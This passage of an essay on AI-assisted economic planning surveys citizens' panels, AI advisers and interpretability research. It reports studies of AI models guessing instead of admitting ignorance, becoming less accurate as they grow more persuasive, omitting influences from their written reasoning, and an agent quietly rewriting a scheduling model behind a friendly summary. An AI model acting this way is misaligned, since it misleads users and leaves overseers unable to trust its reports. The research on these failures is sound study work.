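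Students also have lessons and exams, while most citizens would have to study in their own time. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes often stays around 5%. In a country of 50 million adults, that would still be 2.5 million people, probably more than enough for every affected group to include people who can ask good questions. But they would not be representative of the country. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that advantaged families make more use of optional educational resources. Paid time off for study would reduce the imbalance, but it would also remove much of AI's cost advantage over human teaching.

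Who owns an AI tutor also matters more in civic education than in math, where nobody gains much if a student misunderstands the material. The owner of an AI planner might gain if citizens never learned to ask what the plan leaves out.

### Turning wishes into instructions

A citizen may know what she wants without being able to express it as a weight or a limit. Specialists usually do this translation, but it takes a long time, and no city could pay them to do it with every resident. In *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for fields such as healthcare, transport and education. Their clients' first descriptions were often vague or contradictory. The real goals emerged through repeated meetings, sometimes only after the client had seen a proposed solution.

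In April 2026, Joshua Drossman, Alexandre Jacquillat and Sébastien Martin published *Let's Have a Conversation*, which tested whether AI could do it instead. They used a small version of the San Francisco school problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which allow 59,049 schedules. They built an optimisation agent, a language model that talks to a person, adjusts a mathematical model to fit what the person wants, runs it and proposes a schedule.

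A language model played all 436 decision-makers, in roles such as parent, head teacher and transport coordinator, and no human took part in the conversations. Each decision-maker had a private scoring rule that combined a preferred start time for one school, a limit on how many students could start at once, and a limit on changes to existing hours. The simulated parent had to talk like a parent and couldn't state the rule outright. The researchers counted how often the conversation led to a schedule with the highest possible score.

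| Help given to the simulated person | Best schedule found |
|---|---:|
| Purpose-built agent, one message and one reply | 17% |
| The same, but told to state every wish at once | 26% |
| General chatbot, full conversation | 31% |
| Purpose-built agent, full conversation | 65% |

Conversation helped because the simulated people, on seeing a schedule, expressed wishes they had left out of their first message. One might ask for a later start, then object after seeing how many students would arrive at the same time. This agrees with what the model builders told Lawless and colleagues about human clients, which makes the finding more believable.

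The purpose-built agent did better partly because it already had the school data and a basic model. The chatbot had to work out the problem from the conversation, and often tested schedules one by one instead of optimising. The gap shrank when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, with the chatbot succeeding 45% of the time and the purpose-built agent 63%. Current models are stronger and may have narrowed the gap further.

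Citizens couldn't have caught some of the errors. One version of the agent, which wrote its own code, suggested to a simulated head teacher that some schools might go without a start time, to show how tight the schedule was. The head teacher agreed, and the agent rewrote the model so that a preschool no longer needed a start time. A real parent could not have known from the friendly summary that the new schedule solved a different problem.

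The most successful version could not make that mistake, because it had only four tools for changing the model. It could fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of a goal, set a limit on a goal, or remove an earlier limit. When the head teacher asked for a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere, it replied that no schedule could do both and offered other options. But this safety has a political drawback, because whoever designs the tools decides which wishes people can express. None of the four would let a parent ask for two schools to start at the same time, whatever that time was, so that she could take both children.

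People who express themselves precisely would also have an advantage. The best agent found the best schedule for 73% of simulated people who spoke in numbers and targets, compared with 57% of those who spoke vaguely. This fell to 44% for vague speakers who could tell whether a schedule was ideal but not what was wrong with it.

Real citizens would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because the simulated ones could check at any point whether a schedule was the best possible for them. Without that check, a tired parent might accept the third proposal when the fifth would have been much better. Each conversation also served only one person. Even if an agent helped 436 people express their wishes perfectly, the town would still have to reconcile those wishes by voting or some other method.

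### Answering questions without guessing or persuading

An adviser has to admit when it doesn't know something, and leading AI models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

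Suppose two advisers can each answer 70 of 100 questions about a plan correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 30 and gives about 18 wrong answers, or one in five of all its answers, while the second guesses on only 4% and gives about one wrong answer. Both may sound equally confident. An adviser that could look up figures in the plan would probably guess less, but it would still have to recognize when the plan doesn't contain the answer.

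AI advisers can also mislead people when they are made more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A citizen who prefers the adviser that offers the most information might therefore choose a less reliable one.

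*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI changed people's views of candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations also changed support for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which is closer to a vote on a plan than choosing a candidate is. In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the models to take a side, so the results show how much influence someone could have by writing an AI adviser's instructions, which citizens may never see. The results don't show that an adviser with neutral instructions would sway a vote.

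AI can also help citizens reach a common position, as Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the top-ranked one, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

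The preference was modest, but the method would be cheap enough to use in thousands of neighbourhoods at once. The system did not check facts, so a group that wrongly believed there was plenty of spare cement could have agreed on a clear and popular statement that no plan could carry out. Groups using it for economic planning would need to run each draft through the planner before voting, which would catch such errors provided the planner's own figures were right.

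### When the adviser shares the planner's errors

An AI adviser can miss an AI planner's mistakes if both learned from the same sources. In the earlier hospital example, sending patients home early looked efficient only if the plan gave little weight to the care relatives provide. Suppose a citizen asks an AI adviser whether the plan treats relatives fairly. If the adviser learned from the same economics textbooks as the planner, it may repeat the planner's mistake and assure her that the plan uses the standard method.

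This can happen without any dishonesty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

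If the planner's owner also supplies the adviser, the owner has an additional reason to make the adviser defend the plan. It could do this without making the adviser lie, for example by training it to mention shorter railway journeys before longer hospital waits, or to describe objections as common misunderstandings.

How much it helps to consult several advisers depends on whether their errors share a source. Suppose three advisers are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. If half of each adviser's errors come from something they all share, such as the same textbooks, all three will be wrong on about one question in twenty, which is 50 times as often. The citizen would also be more confident in these wrong answers because the advisers agreed.

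AI advisers from three companies are not necessarily independent. Like human reviewers, they need different training and employers, and it would help to ask each for the best case against the plan instead of a verdict. A public body could also test the advisers by planting known errors in practice plans and counting how many all of them miss. Disagreement between advisers would help even someone who couldn't tell which was right, because she would know where to send a human expert.

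Public models, which a university or public agency trains and anyone can run, would weaken the commercial motive to mislead. If the model's internal numbers are public, people can also keep their own copies, so nobody can quietly change the adviser the week before a vote. But if the state also owns the planner, a state agency's model would be independent only if the agency had a separate budget and managers whom the planning ministry couldn't dismiss. Public ownership also doesn't by itself prevent models from sharing the same errors, particularly if the agency trains its model on the output of commercial ones.

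Citizens don't need to trust an AI adviser if its answers cite data they can check. If it states that 4% of patients returned to hospital within a month, it can link to the record. Most people won't follow the link, just as students in Tennessee seldom used a tutor that was one click away. But a few may be enough, because one nurse who finds a false figure can tell everyone else.

Citations are much less useful for detecting omissions. Every figure in an answer about the hospital plan could be accurate even if the data left out the relatives' work. A citizen who suspected this could ask the adviser to add that work at full value and recalculate the plan, which would reverse the recommendation. Anyone with the same data could repeat that calculation, regardless of who trained the adviser.

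## Citizens' panels chosen by lot

AI tutors and advisers make expertise easier to get, but citizens still need time to use them. If each of 50 million adults studied a plan for one day, they would spend 50 million person-days on it. In a citizens' panel, a public body picks a small group of ordinary people by lot, pays them, and gives them staff and access to experts so that they can study a question and give a judgment. A panel of 150 people that meets for 20 days uses only 3,000 person-days. Cockshott and Cottrell's planning juries rely on the same idea.

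Citizens' panels have two main designs. In a citizens' assembly, members write recommendations together and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, people answer the same questions before and after studying and discussing a subject, and they don't have to agree. An assembly can propose something its organisers never thought of, while a poll gives a clearer measure of how opinions changed.

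### From the invitation to the official response

Most people decline to join a panel, so organisers can't draw its members straight from the population. They usually invite a large random sample, ask who is willing, and then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026, *Maximally Random Sortition*).

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, used a weighted lottery to choose the panel for an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre sent 7,000 letters and received 734 replies. Of those who replied, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and 40 got a place. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who replied and 49% of the volunteers, but the lottery reduced their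 share to 37.5% of the panel.

When volunteers don't mirror the population, choosing a representative panel means giving them unequal chances of selection, as *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out. Suppose graduates are 30% of a country's population but 100 of 200 volunteers. A representative panel of 40 needs 12 graduates and 28 others, so each graduate has a 12% chance of a place and everyone else has a 28% chance. A graduate could more than double her chance by lying about her education. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) shows that under one common selection method, a well-chosen lie can guarantee a volunteer a place.

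Organisers can't set quotas for traits they don't measure. Only 2.5% of the people invited by letter to a Swiss panel volunteered. People who distrust official letters or find AI boring probably stayed away, whatever their age or education.

Once the panel meets, staff brief the members, ideally with material that people on every side of the question have approved. Members work out questions in small groups, put them to experts who disagree, and discuss the answers. Trained facilitators lead the discussions to keep some members from dominating, as managers and the better educated did in the Yugoslav workers' councils. Members then give their judgment in a private questionnaire or a vote on written proposals. The government explains in public which recommendations it accepts, which it rejects and why.

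### How many people a panel needs

Quotas help because a plain lottery can leave a group out entirely, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes. For example, if a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly drawn jury of twelve has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including nobody from it.

| Panel size | Chance of nobody from a 5% group | Margin of error when opinion is evenly split |
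|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 54% | ±28 points |
| 40 | 13% | ±15 points |
| 150 | 0.05% | ±8 points |
| 471 | practically zero | ±4.5 points |

The margin of error is how far the panel's vote could easily differ, by chance, from how the whole population would have voted after the same preparation. The figures assume that everyone drawn takes part, so real panels are less precise.

A larger panel doesn't guarantee that a small group is heard. A panel of 150 can't hold one conversation, so it splits into tables, and a random table of ten has a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If that group were people who depend on rural clinics, most tables would discuss the clinics without any of them.

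### Texas electricity customers

Panels can change what their members know, what their members want and what a government does, and any of these changes can happen without the others. All three seem to have happened in Texas, on a subject close to production planning. Electric utilities there were regulated monopolies, and each had to file a plan for meeting future demand that took customers' preferences into account. Eight utilities held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998.

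In the polls that *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes, each company interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 people by telephone and invited them to a meeting lasting up to a weekend. About 200 came, and most received $200, food and a hotel room for attending. Committees that included consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users prepared the briefing material, and every member had to agree that it was fair.

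Only about 8% of the people the companies tried to reach took part. Participants already knew somewhat more about electricity than the people who stayed at home, but the two groups' policy views differed significantly on only 6% of the questions, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The participants learned a lot, though unevenly. Their average score on factual questions rose by 22 percentage points. In the first poll, the share who could name the agency that regulates electricity rates went from 25% to 75%, but the share who knew how much of their bill paid for fuel fell from 22% to 14%.

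Their priorities changed too. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that before the meetings, more than half of customers wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first. Afterwards that share was often lower, sometimes much lower, while the share who put efficiency first had risen in every poll. Participants had learned that wind and solar power couldn't yet meet most of the demand. Yet the share willing to pay something extra for renewables rose from 52% to 84%. A single survey question could easily have missed that people had become both more realistic about renewable power and more willing to pay for it.

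The polls had no control group. But they used 231 experts in total and produced similar results, so a few charming speakers are unlikely to explain the changes. More than a year after the first poll, its sponsor asked the participants about a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to each monthly bill, and they still approved of it.

The utilities began to include renewable energy in their plans, and a 1999 state law required electricity retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. By 2003, companies had built more than 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) credits the polls with winning over Pat Wood, a leading state regulator. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that the polls weren't the only cause, since Texas also had plenty of wind and the technology was improving. Most of the researchers who wrote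 the two studies helped run the polls, so they had a reason to see the polls as a success.

### South Korea's half-built reactors

South Korea asked its panel the much narrower question of whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop their construction. When work paused in June 2017, the reactors were 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.4 billion, according to NEI Magazine.

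A committee interviewed about 20,000 people by telephone and selected 500, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Participedia, a public catalogue of such projects, describes a 70-page sourcebook in which supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter. After a month of study and a three-day final session, 471 people voted, and 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors.

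Support for finishing the reactors changed little among panel members who took a side. It was 57.0% before they received any information, 59.3% after they had studied the material, and 59.2% after the final session, as Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. But more than a third of the members were undecided at the start, and hardly any were at the end. The process seems mainly to have helped people form an opinion, although some members may have switched in opposite directions, which the totals would not show.

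*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that deliberation on the Korean panel deepened political divides over the reactors. Elsewhere, deliberative polls have reduced polarisation on complex policy questions, according to research summarised in *DeliberationBench* (2026). Planners therefore can't count on a panel to produce agreement.

Moon accepted the result and asked that people who had voted for his promise respect it, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The first of the reactors, now called Saeul 3, started a chain reaction in April 2026, eight and a half years after the vote, and the second was still waiting for a licence, according to World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*. The panel had less lasting influence on the country's nuclear policy. About 53% of its members also wanted South Korea to reduce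 its use of nuclear power in the long run, but construction of two more reactors began in 2025 and 2026.

### The French climate convention

In October 2019, France brought together 150 people to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially just way. Their task came closer to planning a whole economy than the Texan or Korean question, because it covered housing, transport, food, consumption and work. The members split into five groups, so about 30 people did the detailed work on each subject.

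By June 2020 the panel's members had agreed on 149 proposals. They voted down a 28-hour working week, which the group on work had proposed. An AI planner could have helped them by recalculating the total cut in emissions whenever they changed a proposal.

President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries that write regulations. He rejected three of them straight away, including a tax on dividends, and the government weakened others. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in less than four hours, for example, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

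The convention still influenced the law, and a parliament may have good reasons to amend what 150 people propose. But Macron had led the members to expect more. Moon's promise was easier to keep, because his panel chose between two options that were ready to carry out.

### Panels on AI

The Swiss assembly on AI produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. In their opening statement, its members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and opposed letting it make decisions in their place. They would presumably object to an AI planner that did more than propose plans.

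The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a panel how AI and other digital tools could support people in old age, a question closer to a planner's work. Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for such assemblies, reports in *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* that 376 of the 5,000 people invited applied and 78 took part. The panel met on eight days between April and June 2026. It wanted more robots in nursing homes and a chatbot that could handle applications for care, but also neighbourhood nurses whom people could talk to in person. The state parliament agreed to debate the recommendations. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 29 residents spent about 40 hours on guidelines for the county's own use of AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

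Companies have tried deliberative polls too. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 poll in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Six companies took part, including Microsoft and Meta. The people polled were wary of using agents for medical or financial decisions, but less so if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports these findings but does not commit the company to act on them.

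A month earlier, the Stanford lab had asked 254 Americans, 52 of them from Colorado, about that state's law on automated decisions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). That same October, Colorado's governor set up a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts, which met in private (Clark Hill, *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*). This group, not the citizens, wrote the proposal that became the basis for the bill to replace the law (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

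Having AI play the citizens would be much cheaper, but the results so far are poor. Jang and colleagues had six language models each play 498 people, based on survey records from the Korean reactor poll. Before any discussion, the simulated panels' support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. After a simulated debate, all six panels had a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. The outcomes were similar when the simulated citizens couldn't see one another's arguments. Such simulations may still help collect arguments that a human panel should hear.

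### Who picks the experts and the question

The Swiss assembly's first expert speaker was a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which had organised the event, and he spoke again on the second day. One of the assembly's proposals was to secure long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have been right. But people who rely on an organiser to choose the experts can't easily tell what other experts would have told them.

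The choice of briefing could strongly affect how a panel judges an AI planner. The Swiss members viewed AI more favourably by the end. *Science and Technology*, a publications page from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, describes a deliberative poll with a control group in which learning about specific uses made people more supportive of AI in decision-making. The facts may have justified more support, or the briefing may have made AI look good. Comparison with a control group that got no briefing can't show which. A better test would give two panels briefings from rival organisers.

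Texas and South Korea reduced this danger by letting opposing interests approve or write the material. This works when those interests are organised, as oil companies and environmentalists are, but less well for less organised groups such as family carers.

Control over the question is harder to share. Deliberative polls ask people to choose from a fixed set of options, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. The Korean panel voted on finishing or stopping both reactors, so members who wanted to finish only one couldn't vote for that. The Swiss members chose their own topics, but some of their proposals were vague, and others, such as more money for sports clubs and theatres, had little to do with AI. An AI planner could ease this trade-off if it produced new plan variants overnight when panels asked for them.

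A panel that meets once also can't check what became of its advice. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI. Brussels and Paris already have permanent assemblies on other matters. If members rotated, each new group could begin by asking the government what it had done about the last group's recommendations.

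### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if panels made binding decisions, all other citizens would have to defer to them blindly, a problem that better organisation wouldn't solve. Panel members start out resembling the public, but the process is meant to change what they know and think. If their conclusions then differed from public opinion, everyone else would have to live with the decisions of a group that voters didn't choose and can't remove.

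After a month with the same evidence, 59.5% of the Korean panel's members wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% didn't. A citizen who stayed at home can't know which side she would have joined, particularly if the members disagreed about values and not facts. She therefore can't assume she would have reached the panel's conclusion in its place, so that can't be her reason to trust it.

Defenders of panels also point out that people already defer to parliaments and criminal juries. But voters can replace a parliament, and a jury applies existing law to one defendant, whereas a planning panel might set a whole country's housing budget. A more convincing reply is that panel members have no career in the planning ministry to protect and live much like everyone else. Trusting them may well be safer than trusting the ministry's economists, but the public would still be epistemically dependent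 on the panel.

Lafont would keep panels but have them start public debates rather than end them. Ireland comes close to this, since its assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional change only after voters approved it in referendums. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures and written short advisory statements for the official voters' pamphlet.

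This seems the right model for a national plan. A panel would compare the plan variants and publish its reasons, including the minority's, and then parliament or the voters would decide. Many voters would probably never read the reasons and might reject a plan the panel had good grounds to support, but they could also reject a bad plan.

### Which planning decisions suit a panel

Panels are best suited to large choices that take effect slowly, such as whether to build reactors, how much of national output to invest, how many years ahead to plan, and how much food or housing everyone must have. A delay of six months matters little if the result lasts decades. These choices also depend on values. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* asked whose values technocrats would use if they alone decided about the reactors.

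Panels can't make the constant small adjustments that keep an economy running. The French convention took about nine months, and in that time a power grid that recalculates its schedule every five minutes does so about 79,000 times. Panels are also too slow for an emergency, though they could decide in advance who should get fuel first in a shortage.

Small adjustments can still add up to a change of direction. If a planner moved 1% of the remaining hospital electricians to railways every month, hospitals would lose more than a fifth of their electricians in two years, though no single decision would be large enough to send to a panel. A panel could guard against this by requiring the planner to report once the total shift passed 5%, which would happen in the sixth month.

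Decisions that affect each household differently are harder to assign to a panel. Boston's dispute over school hours began when families saw the times for their own schools. A panel could have judged the value of later starts for teenagers, but Boston had 125 schools, so even a panel of 150 would have had only about one member per school, who couldn't have known which families there had a parent who started work at seven.

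## Why a published plan can still be hard to understand

Even if the whole plan is published, the families a panel can't represent may not be able to work out what it means for them, because secrecy is only one reason people can't follow a computer system. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three. A company or government may hide how the system works, the reader may never have learned to read code, or the system may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even a trained reader gets lost.

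A law can end secrecy by forcing a ministry to publish its program and data, although the ministry may have good reasons to hold back medical records or the location of fuel reserves. But publication does little to help someone who can't read the program. A programmer could tell from the code which of the 44 checks in Fernández Salguero's simulation were real tests, but most citizens would have to learn to read code first or rely on a programmer they trust.

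No one could follow a plan with 13.6 billion variables, the size of the largest problem that Deza and colleagues solved, even if it were published and people were taught to read it. A reader who spent one second on each variable would need about 430 years. The only remedy is to simplify the system or add tools that pick out the few facts behind a particular decision.

### Two explanations for closing a factory

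How well such tools work depends on the kind of planner. Suppose an explicit planner, with goals and limits that people have written into its program, decides to close a factory that makes window glass. The planner's operators could explain that the glass adds 100 points to the objective and takes 80 units of labour and 90 of energy to make. At shadow prices of 0.5 points per unit of labour and 0.8 per unit of energy, those resources would add 40 + 72 = 112 points if other producers used them, so the plan scores higher without the factory.

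The workers could compare the energy figure in this explanation with their own meter. They could also work out that the factory would break even at 75 units of energy, so it would have to save at least 15 to stay open. It might have to save more, because shadow prices hold only for small changes, and keeping a whole factory running could make energy scarcer for everyone else. Or the workers could campaign for a limit that forbids closing a town's largest employer. The rest of the plan would lose at least 12 points if the factory stayed open, but voters might think that was worth it.

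This explanation doesn't cover why energy has a shadow price of 0.8. That price depends on what other producers could do with the energy, which in turn depends on the shadow prices of everything else they use. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a full explanation of one price would involve the whole plan.

Suppose the planner is a neural network that learned from 20 years of production records. Its operators can say which score they trained it to raise. They can also change the data about the factory one item at a time and rerun the network. They might find that energy use and distance from a port matter most, and that the network would keep the factory open if energy use fell to 70 units.

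That sounds much like the first explanation, but it is less dependable. In the explicit plan, using less energy can never count against the factory. But a network might keep the factory open at 70 units and close it at 60, perhaps because the few factories in its records that used so little energy were already failing. The distance from a port is even harder to interpret. It may matter because glass is expensive to move overland, or because past governments neglected inland factories and the network learned from their poor results that such places aren't worth keeping. The workers would find the first reason much easier to accept, but the operators' test can't show which one applies.

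| What the workers might ask | Explicit planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| What was the goal? | The objective and its weights | The training score, which the network may pursue imperfectly |
| Which limits mattered? | The constraints that affected the result | Only limits that people imposed from outside |
| What are our labour and energy worth elsewhere? | Their shadow prices | Usually no such figure |
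| What would have saved the factory? | A calculation | Trial runs, which may mislead about similar cases |
| Why did a particular fact count? | Its place in a formula somebody wrote | Often unknown |

### What researchers can read inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to answer the last question by studying a network's internal workings. A network consists of simulated neurons, each of which computes a number from other neurons' numbers. Researchers can see every number but have struggled to work out what the numbers stand for. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that they first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, then gave up and in 2023 began to look for meaningful combinations of neurons instead. By 2025 that approach had problems too. Different teams that mapped the same AI got different results,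 and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had stopped studying single neurons too early. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

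In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's company, Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (each neuron's positive and negative values, taken separately) have one main function. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of neurons, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures don't measure the same thing. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata used modern tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the early language model from the 2023 project, and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

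Other studies support the general idea. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that single neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as the learned combinations do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026), AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

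In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons contribute to its output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but on different occasions. Facts were spread over many neurons, most of which dealt with related concepts. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

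Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's claim "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete account, because neurons act in combination. That objection seems right, and it matters more for oversight than the percentage of neurons that are readable.

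### From a neuron's meaning to a reason

Suppose researchers find that the glass factory activates neurons for high energy use, remote towns and ageing workforces. They could switch off the neuron for ageing workforces and run the network again. If the factory then stays open, the workers' age was part of the cause of the closure. But the researchers still wouldn't know whether the network had treated older workers as slow to retrain, or had treated the closure as fairly harmless because many would soon retire. An explicit planner avoids this ambiguity because somebody had to write down how age counts.

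*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that models trained on market data absorb its patterns without learning opportunity costs, meaning what people would give up to use a resource one way rather than another. A neuron for "expensive to run" might therefore reflect what factories cost to run in an old market, even if energy has since become plentiful.

It's also uncertain how well these methods would work on a production planner. The studies of late 2026 are mostly about language models, whose neurons researchers can describe by reading the text that activates them. A network that restocks warehouses, like Alibaba's, works with delivery times and stock levels, and some of its neurons may track patterns nobody has a word for.

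### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

A planner built on a language model could write out its reasons. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether those steps match what drove the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete chain of thought would mention the hint. In a planning ministry, a memo that mentions the minister's home town might act as such a hint.

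Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time in the lowest-scoring model and 89.9% in the highest-scoring. The exact rates depend on the judging method, and Young had previously found that three methods gave figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases.

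How much people can learn about a decision also seems to depend on whether they see the model's working notes or only its final answer. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working notes, but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. A ministry that published its planner's reports without the working notes could leave out much of what influenced the decision, even if nobody had edited the reports.

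Ordering a model to disclose its influences can make it rely on them more and answer less accurately. In an experiment in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), explicit instructions to disclose hints raised the rate at which models acknowledged them from 51.4% to 86.4%. But accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the rate at which models followed the hints rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Perhaps the instructions drew attention to the hints.

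*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be accurate when the model can't do the task without it. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A planner probably needs written steps to compare energy use at 300 factories, but it could favour the minister's home town without writing anything down. If so, its written reasoning would be less reliable about the favouritism, which voters would most want to know about, than about the arithmetic.

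Operators can test whether a step in the planner's reasoning affected its decision by changing that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a version of this method, inserting errors into a model's reasoning and measuring the effect on what follows. Suppose the planner writes that the glass factory uses 90 units of energy, then decides to close it. If somebody changes the figure to 40 and the planner still closes the factory, energy use probably wasn't the deciding reason.

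### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people can do something with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with a model about as transparent as a model can be. They asked lay people to predict the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplies facts such as floor area by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Everyone was shown the same predictions, but only some people could see the formula.

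In four experiments with 3,800 people, those who saw a short formula were better at guessing its predictions. But they were generally worse at correcting it when it badly overestimated the price of apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The numbers seem to have distracted them from the odd layout. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. People who saw the formula also corrected more of its mistakes in the experiment where they made their own estimate first. An explicit planner's objective is the same kind of formula, so publishing its weights could distract people too.

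Explanations in ordinary language have a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy improved only because people agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right.

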